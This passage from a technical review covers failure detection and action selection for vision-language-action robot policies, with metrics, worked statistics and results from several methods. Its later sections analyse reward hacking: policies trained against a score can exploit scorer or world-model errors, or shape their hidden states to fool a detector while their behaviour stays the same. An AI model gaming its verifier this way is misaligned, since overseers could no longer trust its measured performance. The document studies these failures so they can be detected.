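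In a controlled test, replacing this method with uniform labels reduced balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0. The following results are for new tasks:

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, MLP | Best method other than SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
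| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| π0.5, real robot in a kitchen setting | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Hide-and-Seek did best in every row, but on VLABench it beat cosine distance by only 0.01. The results are averages over false alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25 percent, which would be too high for many robots.

On LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came on average 2 to 8 percent of the rollout's length before the labelled onset. SAFE's MLP raised its alarms an average of 27 percent of the rollout's length after the onset on new tasks with OpenVLA. These averages cover only the failures that each detector caught, and early and late alarms can cancel out, so a detector that is 30 percent early in half the rollouts and 30 percent late in the rest has an average lag of zero. An alarm long before the onset may also be a false alarm in a rollout that later happened to fail. An engineer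 can check this by counting how often the detector raises alarms at the same stage of successful rollouts.

*FailureSpot* instead uses a small number of step-level labels. It first trains a detector on the action score described at the start of this section, then has a person label the rollouts on which that detector is most uncertain. These made up 15 percent of the rollouts from the three training tasks, or about 22. With π0 on new tasks, the MLP version had a step-level AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the best version of SAFE. Choosing the rollouts at random gave 0.78. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing which rollouts to label.

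The gain depended on the policy. With π0-FAST, FailureSpot's step-level AUROC was 0.86, against 0.84 for STAC. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot's better version scored 0.67 and SAFE scored 0.68. When FailureSpot had to identify which OpenVLA rollouts failed, its two versions scored only 0.50 and 0.56 on new tasks. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its successive predictions do not overlap, which weakens one of the method's sources of information.

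### Testing under changed conditions

A detector also needs testing on the kinds of change that occur in use. *SAFECAST* creates these changes with contrast sets, which are variations of familiar situations. The researchers add distractor objects, alter the background or reword the instruction, then run the policy again. They use the new rollouts to train a SAFE-style detector and calibrate its threshold, then test it on further changes such as new objects, lighting and starting positions.

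*SAFECAST* measures performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. In the real-robot test with π0, contrast sets raised the average F1 over nine threshold settings from 0.41 to 0.54. With π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. Some of the improvement may come from more training data, since the contrast sets add rollouts to the original ones.

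But a rule that always predicts failure had an F1 of 0.73 in the π0 test, higher than either detector. Such a rule catches every failure, and its alarms are correct as often as the robot fails. If the failure rate is $p$, its F1 is

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A rule that predicts failure for every rollout gets an F1 of 0.73 when about 58 percent of rollouts fail. The rule would be useless as a monitor because it would stop every successful rollout, so F1 is a poor measure when most rollouts fail. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

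*SAFECAST* computes ROC-AUC from the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold settings it tried. It gives the always-failure rule a value of 0, although a constant score would normally have a ROC-AUC of 0.5. The calculation seems to leave out the part of the curve that the thresholds do not reach. SAFECAST's value of 0.38 on the real robot with π0 therefore does not necessarily mean that it did worse than chance, and the value is not comparable with those in SAFE's table.

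### How little a small test can show

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.84 on ten failures and ten successes, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 1.00, so the detector could be mediocre or nearly perfect. With 100 of each, the interval would be 0.78 to 0.90. Many real-robot tests are closer to the smaller size, such as the cable-handling test by Ward and colleagues, which had nine failures.

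Park and colleagues tested on one held-out real-robot task at a time, with 40 rollouts per task. At the average failure rate for the cube tasks, about 15 of these would be failures. Catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by about 0.03, so Hide-and-Seek's lead of 0.12 over SAFE's MLP is equivalent to catching three or four more failures in each test. Park and colleagues report standard deviations for the simulation results but not for the real-robot results.

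Recording more rollouts of the same task narrows the confidence interval only for that task. Estimating performance on new tasks requires more tasks, because the rollouts of one task may all be easy or all be difficult for the detector. The interval for new tasks should come from resampling whole tasks, but three held-out tasks are too few for this to be reliable.

### Explaining an alarm

A single score can show that something is wrong, but not whether the policy estimated a bowl's position incorrectly or issued the command to close the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND, is designed to provide this information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each hidden state into a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero. Each feature is meant to represent one thing, such as the gripper being near the bowl.

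MIND chooses each feature's name from a fixed list of concepts. The name must be correct nearly every time the feature is active, both on the rollouts used to choose it and on rollouts that were not. For features that represent decisions, Ahmed and colleagues also force the feature to a high value while the robot runs. With OpenVLA, this made the arm move as the name describes on at least 92 percent of steps, up from at most 25 percent, for 12 of 14 motion concepts.

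For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how much of the time it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. The failure score $s$ is a weighted sum of these numbers, so its difference from a reference score $\bar s$ splits exactly into

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is one of the numbers, $\bar z_j$ is its reference value and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 3 and has been active 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. It adds 1.8 to the score. If "gripper near the bowl" has a weight of −2 and has been active 0 percent of the time instead of 60, it adds 1.2. The policy was preparing to close the gripper without representing it as near the bowl, which suggests a premature decision.

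Using the named features did not reduce accuracy in simulation. With π0.5, they had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full hidden state, and raised half as many false alarms. The features explain why an alarm was raised, but do not prove what caused the failure. Forcing a feature to a high value shows that it can influence the robot's actions, but not that it caused the failure in a particular rollout. The method also cannot label a problem missing from its list of concepts.

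### Which measurements matter for an alarm

The survey by Wan and colleagues proposes nine metrics for testing verifiers, but the measurements an engineer needs depend on what the signal is used to decide. If it is used only to raise alarms, the essential measurements are the share of failures caught, the share of successful rollouts flagged, and the time left to intervene after the alarm. The engineer should report all three at the threshold the robot will use, separately for familiar tasks, new tasks and changed conditions. The time left should run from the alarm to the last moment the planned response would still work, minus the time needed to compute the signal.

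The engineer needs to test how well the score ranks candidate actions only if the score is also used to choose actions, and whether a policy can learn to keep the score low only if it is also used to train the policy.

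## Choosing actions and training policies on the model's own score

An alarm checks the score of an action that the policy would have taken anyway. If the robot instead executes the candidate with the best score, that candidate may have won because it is good or because the score overrates it. Choosing by score therefore also selects for errors in the score, and training a policy to score well repeats this selection many times.

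### How much of the gain is real

Suppose a robot samples 16 grasps for the mug and executes the one with the highest score. The grasps' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen grasp scores about 2.5 above the mean on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average 1.25 of that difference is true quality and the other 1.25 is error.

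For other spreads, the gain in quality is

$$m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $m_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. Wan and colleagues argue that a verifier's errors average out when it only ranks candidates produced without access to the score. This is true over all the candidates, but not for the one that wins.

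Only differences between the candidates' scores matter when choosing an action. A score can have a high AUROC across rollouts because it separates easy scenes from hard ones, but this doesn't help choose between 16 grasps in the same scene.

The candidates also have to differ in quality. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026), a method for steering VLAs, points out that extra samples from one policy may be variants of the same failure. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.2 while $\sigma_e$ is still 1, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates gains 1.80 in score but only 0.07 in quality.

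With bell-curve errors, more candidates always help a little. Rare large errors can reverse this. Suppose the score is exact, except that one candidate in 100 gets ten extra points whatever its quality:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is overrated | Gain in quality | Gain with an exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.32 | 2.34 |
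| 256 | 92% | 0.83 | 2.83 |

With 256 candidates, the robot nearly always finds one that the score overrates, and it performs worse than with four candidates. A test on randomly chosen candidates would hardly detect the problem, because the score is right 99 percent of the time.

### Choosing the action that depends most on the inputs

MG-Select needs no outside judge and can work without extra training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed it for token-based VLAs such as π0-FAST. The policy samples four action chunks at each decision. For each token, the method compares the policy's probabilities $P_i$ with the probabilities $Q_i$ that it outputs when the instruction, the robot's joint and gripper readings, or both are hidden:

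$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_i \,\Vert\, P_i) = \sum_v Q_i(v)\log\frac{Q_i(v)}{P_i(v)}$$

It adds up this divergence over the first five tokens, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest total.

Suppose the policy gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 50 percent when the instruction is hidden. If showing the instruction changes the probabilities to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.74 bits. If they stay the same, it is zero. A high score means the inputs made the policy more certain. But the divergence is also 0.74 bits if the policy misinterprets the instruction and gives the wrong token a probability of 90 percent.

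The score uses the divergence at each token, not the probability of the token the policy picked. Each token's probabilities depend on the tokens before it, so two chunks get different scores only if their earlier tokens differ. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its divergence is the same for every candidate. When Jang and colleagues used only that token, the robot succeeded in 44.1 percent of attempts on RoboCasa's 24 kitchen tasks, about the same as the 43.8 percent for a single random sample. Using five tokens gave 48.1 percent, and using all of them gave 44.5 percent. In π0-FAST, early tokens encode the slow, overall shape of the motion and later ones encode the fine detail, which may explain why including the later tokens made selection worse.

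A policy that has never seen a hidden instruction may output meaningless probabilities when it gets one. Jang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the policy with the instruction and robot state randomly removed. The following success rates separate the effect of this training from that of selection, with 100 demonstrations per task:

| Policy | Eight pick-and-place tasks | All 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
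| Ordinary training, no selection | 17.0% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary training, MG-Select | 22.6% | 43.7% |
| Training with hidden inputs, no selection | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| Training with hidden inputs, MG-Select | 31.0% | 48.1% |

On the pick-and-place tasks, combining selection with the extra training added 14 percentage points. Selection contributed 5.6 of these when added before the training and 2.5 when added after it, so most of the gain came from the training. Across all 24 tasks, the combination added 7.9 points, of which selection contributed 3.5 to 5.4. The 168 percent improvement in the paper's summary is a rise from 5.3 to 14.2 percent on pick-and-place tasks with 30 demonstrations. Selection alone reached only 7.2 percent.

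Much of the benefit of selection didn't depend on hiding the inputs. With the specially trained policy, choosing the most probable of four chunks scored 46.8 percent across all tasks, 1.3 points below MG-Select. Increasing the candidates from 4 to 64 raised MG-Select's result by only 0.3 points. This could mean that the candidates were too similar, or that the score didn't separate the best ones from the rest.

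The best real-robot evidence for selection alone comes from two tasks with unfamiliar objects, because the policy had no extra training on them. Successes rose from 17 to 23 out of 32. On four familiar tasks, successes rose from 36 to 46 out of 96, but that comparison also includes the effect of extra training.

### Choosing the most familiar action

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced TACO in *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration*. TACO executes the candidate action that is most familiar in the policy's internal representation. The policy stays frozen, but a separate network must be trained to estimate how often similar cases occurred in the data, and the whole gain depends on that training.

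Counting how often a state appears in the data is difficult because two camera images are almost never identical. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the count with random numbers. Each time a state appears, a program flips a coin and records +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the average for that state. The expected square of the average of $n$ flips is $1/n$, so inverting the squared prediction gives an estimate of the count. For example, a square of 0.01 gives a count of 100. Similar images produce similar predictions, so they share their counts. The method was designed to send a learning agent towards states with low counts, whereas TACO picks the action with the highest count.

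Yang and colleagues' project page shows a robot trying to grasp a marker pen. With π0 alone, the robot often hesitates when grasping and fails, but with TACO it grasps the pen without hesitating. A policy trained on data from several demonstrators may well produce occasional odd samples that a familiarity score can reject.

Familiarity works as a proxy for quality as long as the familiar actions are the good ones. Suppose the usual grasp appeared 100 times in the data but would knock over today's taller mug, while a higher grasp that appeared only twice would work. TACO would choose the usual grasp, even with a more accurate count, because a count contains no information about whether a grasp will succeed. To choose the higher grasp, the network would also have to learn from outcomes, and its score would then no longer be a measure of familiarity.

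### Choosing the action closest to an expert's

In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) train a small network to predict how far a candidate action is from the one an expert would take. For each image in the demonstrations, they sample actions from π0 and measure each action's distance from the demonstrated one. The network learns to output a value that the true distance exceeds only 10 percent of the time. At run time, π0 samples ten candidates and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted distance.

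They tested this on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, with 30 rollouts per task for each method:

| Which action the robot executes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0's first sample | 56% |
| One of ten samples, chosen at random | 57% |
| The average of ten samples | 66% |
| The sample with the lowest predicted distance | 73% |

Averaging the samples needs no trained scorer and provides 10 of the 17 points. The scorer adds the other 7, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 14. Both methods were also tested on a physical arm in two tasks, under normal conditions and with altered lighting, camera position or clutter. Averaging raised success from about 45 to 56 percent, and the scorer raised it to about 67 percent. Averaging probably works here because most samples are small variations of one movement. It would fail if the samples split between two routes.

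These tests may also overstate how well the scorer works. Lyu and colleagues measured how well the predicted distance detects failed rollouts on four LIBERO suites. On tasks absent from the detector's training data, its AUROC was 0.80 on LIBERO-Object but between 0.48 and 0.64 on the other three. In simulation, they tested action selection only on LIBERO-Object. Selection might still work on the other suites, because ranking candidates differs from detecting failed rollouts, but there is no evidence for it yet.

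Distance from one demonstration is also a questionable target. The actions of two experts at comparable moments differed by 0.27 on average, while π0's actions differed from the paired expert's by only 0.16, so another expert's good action would often rate worse by this measure than the policy's own. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may penalise valid actions for this reason.

They also use conformal prediction to turn the predicted distance into an upper bound that holds for 90 percent of sampled actions. The correction adds the same number to every candidate's prediction, so it doesn't change which action the robot chooses. The guarantee also doesn't cover the chosen action, as their appendix states, because picking the lowest prediction favours candidates whose distance the network underestimates. If each of ten candidates independently had a 10 percent chance that its true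 distance exceeded its bound, at least one would exceed it in about 65 percent of decisions, and the robot could be choosing such a candidate in all of them.

Selection also invalidates an alarm threshold that was set on the same score without selection, even though the policy hasn't changed. If 5 percent of single samples exceed the threshold, the lowest-scoring of ten independent samples exceeds it about once in 10 trillion times, so the alarm would almost never go off. Real candidates are less independent because they share a scene, but an engineer still has to calibrate the alarm with selection switched on. SentryVLA uses a different score for its alarms, based on how unusual the policy's hidden state is.

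Selection is also slower than taking a single sample. Sampling ten candidates increased π0's time per decision from 121 to 231 milliseconds, and scoring them added less than one millisecond.

### Training a policy to score well

Best-of-16 selection can only pick up scoring errors among the 16 candidates that the policy produces. Training changes which candidates it produces. If a candidate wins because the score overrates it, the policy learns to produce more like it, and the next round starts from the updated policy. True quality also has a ceiling, since no outcome is better than the mug being safely on the shelf. Once most rollouts are close to that ceiling, nearly all the remaining differences in score are errors, as in the example with $\sigma_q = 0.2$.

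The same thing happens when a policy trains inside a learned world model. Suppose the model is accurate except in one state in a thousand, where it wrongly predicts that the mug sticks to the open gripper. This barely affects its average error on recorded data. But a policy rewarded for lifting the mug can learn to reach that state in every imagined rollout, and it will then fail to lift the real mug. MOPO's uncertainty penalty is meant to prevent this, but a penalty on disagreement can miss such errors, as with the overestimated returns in *Biased Dreams*.

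Training can also change a signal from inside the policy without improving the behaviour. A policy rewarded for low action entropy can learn to always output the same grasp, wherever the mug is. If the reward depends on a detector applied to the policy's hidden states, the network can learn hidden states that score well while the arm moves exactly as before. To score well with a camera-based judge, the robot must at least do something that looks right.

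Wan and colleagues conclude that good average accuracy is enough for a verifier that filters recorded data or ranks policies, but that a verifier used as a training reward must have no region of wrong scores that a search can reach. They apply the same standard to a runtime gate, which decides whether an action may go ahead. This seems too strict for a gate that checks one action from a frozen policy, because nothing is searching for the gate's errors, but it is reasonable if the robot samples again after each rejection. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a separately trained gate used this way, which wrongly accepts 2 percent of invalid actions. If a policy produced only invalid actions in some scene and the gate's errors were independent, the chance of the gate accepting one within ten attempts would be 18 percent.

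### How retraining affects a threshold

Wan and colleagues argue that a failure detector's conformal guarantee holds for a frozen policy but weakens for one trained against the detector, because retraining breaks exchangeability. Filtering rollouts by the detector's scores has a similar effect, because the remaining rollouts are no longer a random sample from the original pool.

Suppose successful rollouts score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and failed ones score 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A threshold of 1.33 flags 5 percent of successes and catches 95 percent of failures. The engineer then trains the policy to keep its score low, and two things can happen:

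| After training | False alarms, old threshold | Failures caught, old threshold | Failures caught, recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 0.8 | Almost none | 37% | 95% |
| Failures score the same as successes used to, and successes don't change | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If all the scores fall, the signal still contains information, and recalibrating the threshold on new rollouts solves the problem. If failures now score the same as successes, the signal no longer contains information about failure. The false alarm rate is still exactly on target, so a check that used only successful rollouts would miss this. After every round of training, an engineer has to recalibrate the threshold and remeasure how many failures the detector catches.

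Recalibrating takes robot time, as Liu and colleagues found with R2-VLA. Online conformal methods update the threshold continuously instead. Wan and colleagues note that these methods' guarantee holds only in the long run, which offers little protection during the first rollouts of a newly trained policy.

They infer their claim about training against a detector from exchangeability. They cite *SAFE* as the example of a detector whose guarantee would weaken, but *SAFE* only monitored its policies and didn't train them against its score. The inference is sound about the loss of the guarantee, but it doesn't show how quickly detection gets worse, or whether it gets worse at all in a given case.

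### What has been measured on robots

The selection results above come from real or simulated robots, where success meant completing the task. They show that choosing among four or ten candidates can help, but not how far one can optimise a robot policy for a high score before its real performance falls. Wan and colleagues found no study that had measured this for a learned robot verifier.

The closest evidence from robots involves an outside judge. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) use a vision-language model to draw a path for the gripper on the first camera image. At each decision, the robot samples five action chunks and executes the one that follows the path most closely. Zhang and Shah then fine-tune the policy only on rollouts that completed the task, which excludes any where the robot followed the path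 but dropped the object. Fine-tuning improved the policy by 10 percent on average in simulation, and on the real robot the gain was within 5 percent of the gain from expert demonstrations. These results support training on verified successes, but they provide little evidence about training on a score alone, and even less about training on the policy's own score.

The measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. Researchers use a large reward model in place of human judgement and train a smaller one, the proxy, on its preferences. They then optimise a language model against the proxy and check the result with the large model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed this way that the true reward, as scored by the large model, first rises with the square root of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, then levels off or falls.

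Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation has no more real information to draw on. The logarithm makes this limit hard to raise, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases it by only 41 percent. The formula fits their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It also follows from a model much like the mug example, in which one has to choose among independent bell-curve draws using imperfect comparisons.

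The statistical argument doesn't depend on language, so robot policies should show the same effect. But the numbers don't apply to them, because action entropy and familiarity don't come from preference comparisons and so have no $M$. No one knows where the peak would be for a policy trained on these signals.

### Checking with verifiers held out of training

Wan and colleagues propose a test that would measure the effect on robots. An engineer trains the policy with one verifier and keeps a panel of others out of training. At each checkpoint, the panel scores the rollouts that the training verifier passed, and the engineer records the share the panel rejects. That share should stay low if the policy is really improving and rise if it has only learned to satisfy the training verifier.

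The panel also gives an estimate of how much of the improvement is real:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the change in the training verifier's score between the first and last checkpoints, and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the change in the panel's score. If the training verifier's estimate of the success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent and the panel's from 48 to 57, the ratio is 0.3, so less than a third of the gain appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training verifier's rose. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both changes alongside the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training verifier's score has hardly changed.

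They also recommend measuring the training verifier's error on rollouts from the first and last checkpoints, labelled the same way. If the verifier wrongly passes 5 percent of failures at the start and 40 percent at the end, the policy has moved towards failures that the verifier accepts. Another test is to search for behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts, which would find the rare overrated candidates that a random sample misses.

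The panel is useful only if its members make different mistakes from the training verifier. For a policy trained on its own entropy or familiarity, no member should take that policy's hidden states as input, and at least one should use a different camera or the simulator's true state. Two vision-language models built on the same pretrained network might both wrongly pass a rollout that leaves a mug standing just in front of the shelf. The panel also stops being independent if the engineer keeps choosing the checkpoint it scores highest, since this is best-of-N selection on the panel's score. A person should therefore label some of the final rollouts, including some that every verifier passed.
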